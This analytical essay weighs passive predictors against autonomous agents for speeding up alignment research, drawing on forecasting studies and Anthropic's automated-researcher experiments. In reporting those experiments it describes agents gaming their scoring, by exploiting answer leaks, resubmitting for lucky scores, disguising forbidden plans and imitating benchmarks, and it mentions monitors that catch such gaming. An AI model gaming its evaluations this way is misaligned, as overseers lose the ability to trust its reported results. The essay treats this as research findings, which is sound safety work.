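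In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say that the evidence on compute is mixed and that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

All these estimates concern research that makes AI more capable. Alignment research may hit the limit later, because many of its experiments adjust an existing model instead of training a new one. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed said that such fine-tuning uses quite a small fraction of compute and that a lack of talent limits it more. The researchers also said that small experiments usually take longer to code than to run, so an agent could save plenty of time. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, or the reverse. One researcher thought that training on human feedback, an important alignment technique, might not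 improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers who have to test on the largest models will wait for long runs whether they use a predictor or an agent.

### Parallel and sequential work

The project takes 30 days when the ten rounds run one after another. If the rounds are independent, for instance because they try the same training method with ten different mixes of examples, ten agents can run them at the same time. The rounds then take 2.5 days in total, and with five days of human review the project takes 7.5 days.

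The researcher with the predictor gains much less. She can prepare a second experiment while the first is running, so the runs no longer hold her up, but she still has to do 5.5 days of work in each round. Her ten rounds take 55 days instead of 75. The agents' advantage thus grows from 2.5 times to about 7 times when the work is fully independent. (This assumes that five days are still enough for the review, and that ten runs can have processors at once.)

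Removing rounds also saves less calendar time when agents run experiments in parallel. If a forecast shows that four of ten simultaneous runs are pointless, skipping them saves computing, but the other six still take 2.5 days. A predictor speeds up research most when experiments are long and have to run one after another.

Measured speed-ups from parallel agents mostly fall short of the ideal. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents completed about 18 trials an hour, eight times a single agent's rate. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the same team of agents was tested on one, two and four processors. The average time per experiment was 2.18 times shorter with four processors than with one. Training took only a few minutes, and the agents' reasoning and file handling took just as long with more processors. If Amdahl's law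 describes this set-up, about 72% of the time could be split among processors, and even unlimited processors would give a speed-up of no more than about 3.6 times.

More trials also don't bring proportionally more progress. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), the best score from four parallel agents was 21% better than one agent's on a programming-contest problem, but no better on a task of improving a small language model. On the contest problem, the four agents' best score rose by only 1.2% during the second half of the budget. One likely reason is that agents with similar knowledge have similar ideas.

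Economists allow for this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, when λ is below 1, doubling the parallel research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If λ were 0.5, going twice as fast would take four times as many researchers. Liang mentions a similar problem in human teams, Brooks's law, which observes that adding programmers to a late project increases the communication they need. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed worried that many AI workers would spend their time reviewing one another's code.

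Agents can divide up some research easily, such as testing one method on many models, repeating a run to see whether the result was luck, trying many settings, or working on unrelated questions. The search for the cause of an unexplained failure is harder to divide, because each result changes what is worth checking next. Toner and colleagues call this serial experimentation, and note that in many fields even teams of top experts can't avoid it by reasoning. A single long training run is also sequential, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it, though adding processors can up to a point.

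People sometimes choose to work in sequence when they could work in parallel. Safdar and Saadeldin ran one experiment at a time because they wanted to know what each change had done, and thought parallel runs would make failures harder to diagnose. They accepted that this would take ten weeks of elapsed time. That choice can be sensible in alignment research, because a method that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working on the next model.

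Parallel agents can raise the field's output even when they can't finish any one project sooner. Liang makes this point with Gustafson's law (a companion to Amdahl's), which says that people often use extra capacity to take on more work instead of doing the same work faster. Ten agents on ten separate alignment problems might produce ten times as many results a month, even if each result takes as long as before.

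## What can a predictor speed up when people run the experiments?

A predictor can influence which experiments people run, though it can't run them itself. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 plan for Scientist AI that choosing good experiments doesn't require an agent, and they describe a research cycle in which people take all the actions.

### The predictor-led research cycle

Scientist AI starts with data, produces several theories that could explain it, and gives each theory a probability. It then proposes experiments whose results would help tell the theories apart. People perform or simulate the experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

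Suppose the researcher who wants to reduce sycophancy has two theories about its cause, which she thinks are equally likely. Either the model can work out the right answer but has learned to agree with users anyway, or it can't work out the answer and falls back on what the user said. As a test, she could ask the model the same questions without mentioning anyone's opinion. The chance that it gets most of them right is 90% under the first theory and 10% under the second.

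Bengio and colleagues want the system to favour experiments with a high information gain, meaning that the result should remove a lot of uncertainty about which theory is true. The standard formula is

IG(e) = H(Y | e) − E_θ[H(Y | θ, e)],

where *e* is the experiment, *Y* is its outcome and θ is a theory. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The formula takes the uncertainty about the outcome and subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain if the researcher knew which theory was true.

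In her case, the two theories together give a 50% chance of a good score, so the first term is 1 bit. If she knew the true theory, the chance would be 90% or 10%, and the entropy would be 0.47 bits either way. The gain is therefore 0.53 bits. If both theories gave a 50% chance of a good score, the outcome would be just as uncertain, but the gain would be zero because neither result would favour either theory.

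Nobody could score every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network, the experiment generator, to suggest good ones. They would use GFlowNets, a method for training networks that sample options at random but pick high-scoring ones more often. Calculating each score in full would mean going through many combinations of theories and outcomes, so a second network learns to estimate the scores from synthetic examples. Each example takes three steps:

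1. An exploratory version of the generator suggests an experiment.
2. Scientist AI samples a relevant theory, with likelier theories coming up more often.
3. Scientist AI samples an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and that someone has done the experiment.

It then calculates log[P(y | θ, e) / P(y | e)], which is high if the theory makes the outcome much more likely than it seemed before. In the sycophancy example, this is 0.85 bits when the theory predicts the outcome correctly and −2.32 bits when it doesn't. The first case happens nine times in ten, so the average, which is the information gain, is 0.53 bits. Once the second network can estimate this average, the generator trains on those estimates. None of the training needs a real experiment. A guardrail would screen the suggestions for dangerous or unethical ones.

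People still do the rest of the work, from choosing the problem to judging the result, and they also have to put the results in a form the predictor can use. Bengio and colleagues (2026) discuss the objection that a competitive AI would have to run experiments and gather information itself. They reply that people or auditable program code can do this while the predictor stays passive. Their reply answers a worry about safety, but the work takes as long as before if people do it.

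Information gain also leaves out time. An hour-long experiment and a three-week one get the same score if they are equally informative. A researcher in a hurry would want to divide the gain by the expected duration.

### Replacing experiments with forecasts

A predictor saves the most time when its forecast makes an experiment unnecessary. If a researcher has 20 ideas for reducing sycophancy, of which 2 would work, and she tests them in random order, she needs ten tests per success on average.

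Now suppose a predictor flags 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. On average, it flags 1.6 of the 2 good ideas and 3.6 of the 18 bad ones. A flagged idea works 1.6/5.2 = 31% of the time, compared with 10% for an idea picked at random, and she needs only 3.25 tests per success. In general,

tests per success = 1 + (bad ideas / good ideas) × (share of bad ideas flagged / share of good ideas flagged),

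which here is 1 + 9 × 0.25.

By this formula, a predictor helps most in fields where most ideas fail. The same predictor would cut the tests per success from 100 to about 26 if one in a hundred of her ideas worked, but only from 2 to 1.25 if half of them did.

She also discards some good ideas without testing them, a fifth of them in this example, and she won't find out which. That hardly matters if she has plenty of ideas and any of several would do. But if only one of the 20 could solve the problem, there is a one-in-five chance that she throws it away. She could test a few rejected ideas at random, which might recover a good one and would show her how often the predictor is wrong.

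The speedup also depends on how well she chooses ideas without the predictor. If she picks 60% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones on her own, she needs only seven tests per success, so the predictor makes her about twice as fast rather than three times.

### How well can language models forecast research results?

Nobody has tested LawZero's full design on research questions, so the evidence comes from ordinary language models. In an early and widely noticed study, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues asked models and 171 neuroscientists to choose between the real version of a recent abstract and one altered to report a different result. The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, and the experts 63.4%. Models and people found different abstracts difficult, which suggests that they could usefully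 work together.

But a researcher planning an experiment can't compare the true result with a false one. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, call the neuroscience task easy because even a small fine-tuned model gets more than 80% right. For a test closer to a real decision, they took pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and removed all mention of the results. The task was to say which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. At least one idea in each test pair was published after the model's training data ended.

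Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool that finds and summarises related papers, GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs from language processing, some of them about alignment, it got 64.4%, while majority votes of five experts got 48.9%. The best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, got 60%. The set is small, and the system beat the majority votes by only seven pairs, but these results give little evidence that experts are good at this task.

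Fine-tuning also works on small models. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to predict which of two methods from public leaderboards scored higher. It was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. The paper left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which are the hardest to predict.

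In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five frontier models to predict a small machine-learning program's score after a change, rather than only choose the better of two ideas. They collected 288 proposed changes, half of them meant to make the score worse, and ran each one. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the real results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit and 0 is none. Under a simple statistical model, always running the change that Opus ranks highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best available change.

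All five models systematically underestimated large effects, which are the ones a researcher is looking for. Accuracy also varied a lot by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such forecasts can help decide what to run first but can't yet replace the experiments. They didn't compare the models with humans, and they ran each change only once, so some of the apparent errors may be noise in the training runs.

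*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a predictor can speed up research. A research agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step, and a language model chose which one to run by reading the plans, the code and the earlier results. With the model choosing, the agent reached the same score in 14.9 hours instead of 24. This 38% reduction is close to the four rounds in ten that a researcher with a predictor would have to skip to keep up with a supervised agent. However, the agent used for comparison in effect picked its candidates at random, so a researcher who already chooses sensibly would gain less.

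In a separate test on pairs of candidates, a model's forecasts were right 65–67% of the time when it could only read. When it could also run small pilot experiments, its accuracy rose to 79% with five minutes per decision and 84% with four hours. A predictor that only answers questions can't run these pilots, so the researcher has to run them herself.

### Do the forecasts hold up for new kinds of experiment?

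The most important alignment experiments are often new. Researchers want to know how an untried method will work on a model more capable than any they have studied.

Wen and colleagues tested their system on unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and the system had to predict whether the idea beat an existing method. It was right in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%, well below its 77% on published ideas. Coin tosses would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system has any skill on new ideas.

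These accuracies can be converted only roughly to the example with 20 ideas, because the ideas in the studies did not divide neatly into good and bad. If a filter is as good at keeping good ideas as it is at rejecting bad ones, its accuracy on pairs of one good and one bad idea equals the share of good ideas it keeps. An accuracy of 77% then means 3.7 tests per success, close to the figure in the example. At 63.6%, the researcher needs 6.1 tests per success and loses more than a third of her good ideas.

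Results from other sciences are less encouraging. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and human experts on 405 questions that specialists wrote about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered 14–26% correctly and the experts about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without the experiment to about 80% on those they thought predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. Frontier models have improved since then, but average accuracy isn't enough, because a researcher can safely skip an experiment only if she knows that the forecast for that experiment is reliable.

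LawZero's training aims for calibration, which would make a real difference here. But when the data have little bearing on a question, a calibrated predictor will give an answer close to the usual success rate for ideas of that kind, and the researcher has to run the experiment. The predictor also can't confidently forecast the outcomes of the experiments with the highest information gain. So it mainly removes experiments with foreseeable results, and how much time this saves depends on how many of those people currently run.

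*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests predictors on almost the same question that the researcher with the sycophancy experiment had. The benchmark contains more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on given data will cause a particular alignment failure. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, and reserves the five most capable models for testing, to imitate forecasting for a strong new model from weaker ones. Frontier models are "not naturally good" at this task. Accurate forecasts would save time and would also let developers fix the data before training. Developers who instead repeatedly train a model, find a failure and train again can end up fitting the model to the tests, or even teaching it to hide the problem.

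### The cost of asking by hand

To use a predictor, the researcher has to turn her problem into true-or-false statements. "Would more examples help?" is too vague, because it leaves out the model, the number of examples, the test and how large an improvement counts. Specifying these details can be useful discipline, but it takes time.

The researcher also has to supply the context with every question, because the predictor has no memory. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues explain that feeding Scientist AI's outputs and new observations back into the next query could turn it into an agent, which they want to avoid when using it as a pure predictor.

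Giving a model records of earlier experiments can improve its predictions more than choosing a stronger model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 hours of processor time. They asked Claude Opus 5 to rank new experiments by how much each would improve performance. The average rank correlation with the real results, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.51 without records of earlier experiments in the same setting and 0.77 with them. In one setting they compared 13 models, and the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. When the model chose 24 experiments over eight rounds, having the records increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%.

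Records from other settings helped too, but less, and they can mislead. A change to the optimiser, the part of the training program that updates the model's weights, had mostly helped elsewhere but hurt in a setting that already used a version of it. A simple statistical method that relied on similar past experiments got this wrong, while the language model predicted the loss almost exactly. For an alignment team, the lesson is to keep careful records of failed experiments as well as successful ones. Pasting these records into a query takes seconds, but someone has to write them and decide which are relevant.

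In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the three strongest models also forecast better when they could see the code for a change as well as a description. So the researcher may get her best forecast after she has already built the experiment, when it can only save her from running it.

If the predictor returns 0.3, the researcher still has to work out why the number is low and what to change. The Explainer can list the intermediate statements behind an estimate, which should help. She can also ask about variations, but ten settings with two options each make 1,024 combinations, and by hand she will try perhaps a dozen. Sometimes she may get no number, because the system, according to LawZero, withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of serious harm too much. That could affect alignment researchers who build deceptive models to study them.

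A predictor can still be practical for big decisions. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues took about nine minutes to read two ideas and make a forecast. If writing a query takes ten minutes, asking about all 20 ideas takes less than half a day. When an idea takes 103 hours to carry out, asking the predictor saves time overall if more than about one query in 600 spares the researcher such a project. The time spent writing queries matters for small decisions, where each answer saves only a few minutes.

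### Debugging one question at a time

Debugging consists largely of small decisions. Suppose the researcher retrains her model, the program runs without errors, and the sycophancy score gets worse. The good and bad replies might be swapped in the training examples, the test might have loaded the old model, or the new model might have learned to correct users who are right.

She describes the problem and asks the predictor about each of these. The swapped replies get the highest probability, 0.4, so she prints a few examples. They look fine. She adds them to the original description and asks again, and the old model now gets the highest probability. She checks the file name, which is correct, but notices that the file is smaller than it should be. That suggests a cause that wasn't on her list, so she has to write a new question.

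The forecasts are useful here because they help her choose which check to do first. But she can't prepare the questions in advance, because each depends on the last result. Covering every possible path through just six yes-or-no checks would take 63 questions. If it takes her ten minutes to write a query, run the check and paste in the result, a search with 30 steps takes five hours. An agent that needs one minute per step would finish in half an hour, even if it chose its checks no better than she did. It would also have access to all the files, whereas the predictor has only what she included, and she may have left out the line that matters.

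These timings are illustrative, and no study has compared debugging with a pure predictor to debugging with an agent. The difference depends on the number of steps. Making each step ten times faster saves little time at one step per week but a great deal at 30 steps per day.

### When better choices outweigh slower work

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to help human scientists "dramatically accelerate scientific progress". The best-known precedent for this is protein folding, where a system that only predicts protein structures has spared biologists a great deal of slow laboratory work. That system depended on decades of measured structures to learn from, and alignment researchers have no comparable data.

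The case for predictors is strongest when experiments are slow, most ideas fail and forecasts are accurate. The table combines the 20 ideas with the model of rounds. In that model, each experiment takes 5.5 days of work for the researcher with a predictor and half a day for the agent, plus the time to run it. The table leaves out the time people need to check the agent's results.

| Who does the work | Accuracy of forecasts | Days per success, 2-day runs | Days per success, 20-day runs |
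|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with predictor | 80% | 24 | 83 |
| Researcher with predictor | 64% | 46 | 157 |
| Agent choosing at random | none | 25 | 205 |
| Agent with forecasts | 64% | 15 | 126 |
| Agent with forecasts | 80% | 8 | 67 |

When runs take two days, a researcher with a predictor that is 80% accurate is about as fast as an agent that chooses at random, and when runs take twenty days, she is about two and a half times as fast. With the accuracy that Wen and colleagues measured on unpublished ideas, runs would have to last more than a week before she was faster than the agent.

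Agents don't have to choose at random, though. All the forecasts in these studies came from language models, and Foster and colleagues used the same model to write the candidate programs and to choose between them. If the agent's forecasts are as good as the researcher's, it stays ahead, as it did in the model of rounds, so she needs a clearly better predictor. If her predictor is 80% accurate and the agent's forecasts are 64% accurate, she overtakes it once runs last longer than about five days, provided the agent can't use her predictor too.

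## What have agents achieved when they ran the whole research loop?

The agent's speed in the examples so far was an assumption. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which agents chose, built, ran and analysed alignment experiments themselves. Both studies used problems on which a program can score success, which Wen and colleagues call outcome-gradable.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

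The problem in the April study stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model labels training examples, with plenty of mistakes, and a model eight times its size has to learn from those labels. On the main task, the models had to say which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered,

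PGR = (A − W) / (S − W),

where *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels, and *A* is the accuracy it reaches with only the weak model's labels. If *W* were 60% and *S* were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two researchers reached one of those scores in seven days, and nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, reached the other in five more days. Each agent had its own workspace, and they shared a code store and a forum for findings. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a scoring service, which returned the method's PGR.

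The comparison favors the agents. They began with working code for the humans' methods, so their five days came on top of the humans' seven. They could submit as often as they liked, and the service scored them on the same test data that produced the final figure, so they could partly fit their methods to that data. The five days also don't include the work people did to pick the problem, build the datasets, and give each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little less than three times the human score.

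The agents also worked for 800 hours, compared with 112 for two people working eight hours a day for seven days. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its second study, those 112 hours would cost $16,800, close to the agents' $18,000. The April result is therefore poor evidence that an hour of an agent's work achieves more than an hour of a person's. The agents' clearest advantage was in calendar time, because they could work in parallel.

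Wen and colleagues add that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Researchers who followed their forecasts would have skipped some of these experiments. A good predictor might have rated the experiments higher, but nobody has checked.

### How well the methods transferred

Anthropic then tried two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and coding, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. The researchers could adjust a method's settings but not its design. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much worse on coding.

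In a harder test, Wen and colleagues used a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task to train Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with Anthropic's normal training systems. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method corrects the weak labels using the strong model's preferences between replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the preferences was too crude. They tried only one method, so this is weak evidence about the other methods, but it shows that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a usable result on a production model.

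The agents also gamed the scoring. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the right answers, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Others trained many copies of a model and kept the one that happened to score best, or used the scoring service to work out some of the answers. Researchers found and disqualified these entries, but they hadn't predicted the tricks.

Limiting the number of submissions didn't help much. It suppressed the gaming only when the agents got about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work, and at any practical limit they just used their submissions more carefully. A limit that tight would also take away most of the feedback that lets an agent work fast. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the finished methods on completely new datasets instead.

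### Free iteration and fixed plans

While building the April system, Wen and colleagues tried several ways of organising the agents' work. The agents generally did better with less imposed structure.

First they tried a fixed workflow, in which an agent proposed ideas, planned, wrote code, ran a quick check, trained the full model, analysed the result and started again. Agents did worse with this workflow than with none. It led them into full training runs even when an idea depended on an untested assumption. Agents that could choose their own steps tested the assumption with a small experiment first.

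They also had Claude write a long list of specific ideas before the work began. The agents then made much less progress than when they started from a vague direction and formed ideas as they went. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and agents committed to a list kept using computing power on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after the first bad results. The list was also heavily weighted towards a few popular approaches.

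A third comparison concerned how to pick the next idea. Evolutionary search keeps and modifies ideas based only on their scores, so it may abandon a whole approach because one wrong setting made a good idea score badly. An agent that reads the training logs can find the setting, fix it and rerun the experiment.

Finally, they tried three ways for agents to learn from one another's findings. In two, an agent had to query a database, by keyword or through a search tool. In the third, an agent could browse all the findings in its own workspace. Browsing worked best, because agents came across useful findings they wouldn't have known to search for.

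This last result is the most relevant to research with a predictor. A researcher who sends questions one at a time learns only about the possibilities she has thought of, so she won't find out about a file she never mentioned. The result about lists counts against having the predictor rank twenty ideas in January and then working down the list until June. She would do better to ask again after every experiment, though each new question takes her time.

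But these tests compared agents with other agents. A person with a predictor can also browse her own files, read the logs and change her plan whenever she likes, though she does all this at human speed. Wen and colleagues also say that the findings come from development runs and that they did not validate them at full scale.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) found independent evidence that feedback between experiments helps. Their Stanford system, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, turns written ideas into code and runs them. In one test, GPT-5 had to find ways to train a small language model to a lower error in a fixed time. One version of the system proposed 240 ideas without seeing any results, while another proposed 240 in three batches of 80 and saw the results after each batch. The two did about equally well at first, but the version with feedback did much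 better from the second batch on.

That version pulled ahead after seeing results only once. A person could easily study one batch of results, so iteration may keep much of its value even with a slow human step between batches. But writing 240 programs would be hard for a person, and a predictor wouldn't write them.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), from another Anthropic project, describes an agent that fine-tunes models to remove safety failures, including sycophancy and political bias. The agent outperformed baseline methods that did not adapt to their results.

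In the Stanford experiments, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding clearly better ideas as it received more feedback, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. The agents' best program cut the training time needed to reach a target error from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. On a second task, training a model to solve mathematics problems, the agents reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course. All three models date from 2025, so today's agents would probably do better.

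### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). For each problem, the agents looked for a training method that would reduce the failure in a small open model.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five others, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated a research loop until their scores stopped rising or 48 hours had passed. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, proposed a method, and described it in a short paper. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes, sent it to be scored, and posted the result for the others.

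Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which made it hard to do well by improving on one benchmark alone. For example, a method that closed 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero overall, while one that closed 20% on all three would score 20%.

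On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

To compare the agents with humans, Anthropic collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

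Humans had about four ideas per failure, which comes to at most 34 hours of work and about $5,100. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for a team of five, the agents worked 32 hours and cost $128, not counting the processors. So humans and agents needed roughly the same number of hours to reach the same point, but the agents were about forty times cheaper.

The researchers had a serious handicap, because they never saw a result and had no chance to fix their ideas. Anthropic implemented each one as written. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so one zero component makes the whole score zero, and the cause may have been a single fault that one trial run would have exposed. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to get ahead. The agents' figure is partly luck, because it is the best of roughly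 150 scored methods and the measurements are noisy.

Chen and colleagues accept these points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A retitled version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, makes a narrower claim and calls the human ideas "one-shot". Because the agents could iterate and the people could not, the experiment tests iteration at least as much as it tests agents. People who could run their own experiments, with or without a predictor, might have done much better.

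In a follow-up on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues ran some searches in which agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, the standard method of training a model on example answers, and could change only the examples. The best methods covered 4.5% of the distance to a perfect score with examples of any permitted kind, and 6.0% with public data only. When the agents could also train the model to match a teacher made from a copy of itself, they reached 18.7%, and with no restrictions they reached 26.4%. These were single runs on one small model. The researcher in the earlier examples wanted to know which mix of training examples would work best. If these results are typical, asking a predictor about a hundred mixes would produce a hundred forecasts of small improvements. The agents found larger gains because they could also change the kind of training.

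### Do agents need a human's first idea?

In 30 runs, Chen and colleagues also gave agents one of the human researchers' ideas as a starting point. The agents implemented it faithfully and then improved on it, but they could drop it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups ended up with similar scores.

They then tried more variety on jailbreaks, comparing teams that had no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams in which each of the five agents had a different one, with seven runs of each kind. The differences were small, and the teams without a human idea finished highest on average. Giving each agent a different idea made the early proposals more varied, but after about 20 methods this advantage had gone and the agents had drifted towards one family of methods. Separate directions had helped a great deal in the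 April study, but the task, the model and the kind of direction all differed between the two studies, so it is hard to know why the results differed.

In the test, one more idea from an experienced researcher added nothing measurable. But every team also read a survey of research by people, and its methods drew on that research, so the result doesn't mean that human ideas are worthless to agents.

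This result suggests that a good starting point matters little when each attempt takes little time. If five agents work for the full 48 hours and score 150 methods, each method takes 1.6 agent-hours. A poor first choice then wastes an afternoon at most, and a predictor that improved the choice would save about that much time.

People may also matter more where agents have no score to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study from late October, looked at people directing agents that create new benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal part, particularly in coming up with ideas. Anthropic's agents in both studies, by contrast, started with benchmarks that people had already chosen and checked.

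### What did the extra rounds achieve?

Agents can run many more rounds than people, but later rounds may add little. To test this, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the rankings for two failures and audited the resulting models. In the audit, another AI invents conversations meant to provoke the failure. Each model gets a score from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the untrained model scored 8.7 in the audit. A method near the bottom of the ranking reduced this to 7.8, a middling one to 2.5 and the winner to 2.1. On deception, the middling method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. The winning methods had higher benchmark scores than the middling ones but nearly the same audit scores. With only four methods tested per failure, Chen and colleagues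 leave open whether this pattern is general. If it is, a slower researcher who stopped at a middling method would get most of the benefit.

The choice of tests made a larger difference. When a team had only one prompt-injection benchmark to work on, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so on one of them it made the model worse. An agent that runs 150 rounds against a poor test mostly improves at that test rather than at the real problem. Choosing tests that capture the real problem takes human judgement, however quickly the agents work.

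The checks on general ability were also fairly loose. A method failed them only if the model's score clearly dropped, in practice by more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the score for following instructions on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Some of the safety gain may therefore have come with a loss of ability that a developer wouldn't accept.

In two larger experiments, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. With the larger model, the agents found their best acceptable method on about the fourth day, and 112 later submissions didn't improve on it. Several methods scored higher but made the model refuse harmless requests too often, so the rules excluded them.

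There was less detected gaming than in April. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents disguised a forbidden plan or built training data that imitated the benchmarks. Only one flagged method reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

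The study also covered production models, where the April method had failed. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data. After more than 50 attempts, it raised the early version's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples.

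This is stronger evidence than anything in the April study that agents can produce usable alignment results. But the agent was working directly to improve its score on that audit, while Anthropic's normal training has many other aims. The audit covered only ten failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

### Speeding up training code

Anthropic has a simpler test that it repeats with every new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

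These numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all start from the same code. The figures also leave out how long Claude took, so we can't calculate research throughput from them.

This is close to the worst kind of task for a predictor, because each measurement takes few resources and progress comes from trying many changes quickly. But success is this easy to measure in very little alignment research.

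### Predictors inside agents

No published study seems to have compared researchers using a predictor with researchers using an agent on the same problem. The closest experiments compare an agent that contains a predictor with the same agent without one.

Foster and colleagues found that forecasts cut an agent's time to a given score from 24 hours to about 15. They also estimated how much perfect forecasts would help. Without forecasts, the agent averaged 0.684 over 20 machine-learning tasks, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. Forecasts raised the average to 0.711, and adding pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. To approximate perfect forecasts, Foster and colleagues ran every candidate program at each step, kept the one with the best validation score, and counted only that program's running time. With this method, the agent scored 0.748.

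Forecasts alone captured about 40% of the possible gain, and forecasts with pilots captured about 70%. Even perfect choices helped only moderately, because the agent could choose only among programs it had written. A person with a predictor has the same limit, since forecasts can help her choose the best of her ideas but can't improve it.

Two other studies report larger or similar benefits. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, built an agent that forecasts which solutions will work before it tests any. It converged six times as fast as agents that tested everything, and it scored 6% higher, although its forecasts were right only 61.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that their model's forecasts improved when it could read records of earlier experiments. Even records from other settings raised the best improvement in a simulated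 research project by 11.6%. In that project, the model chose from candidates that had already been tried, so it never had to write any code.

These experiments are good evidence that prediction speeds up research when something else quickly does the building and running. They don't show how fast a person would work if she had the predictions but did everything else herself.

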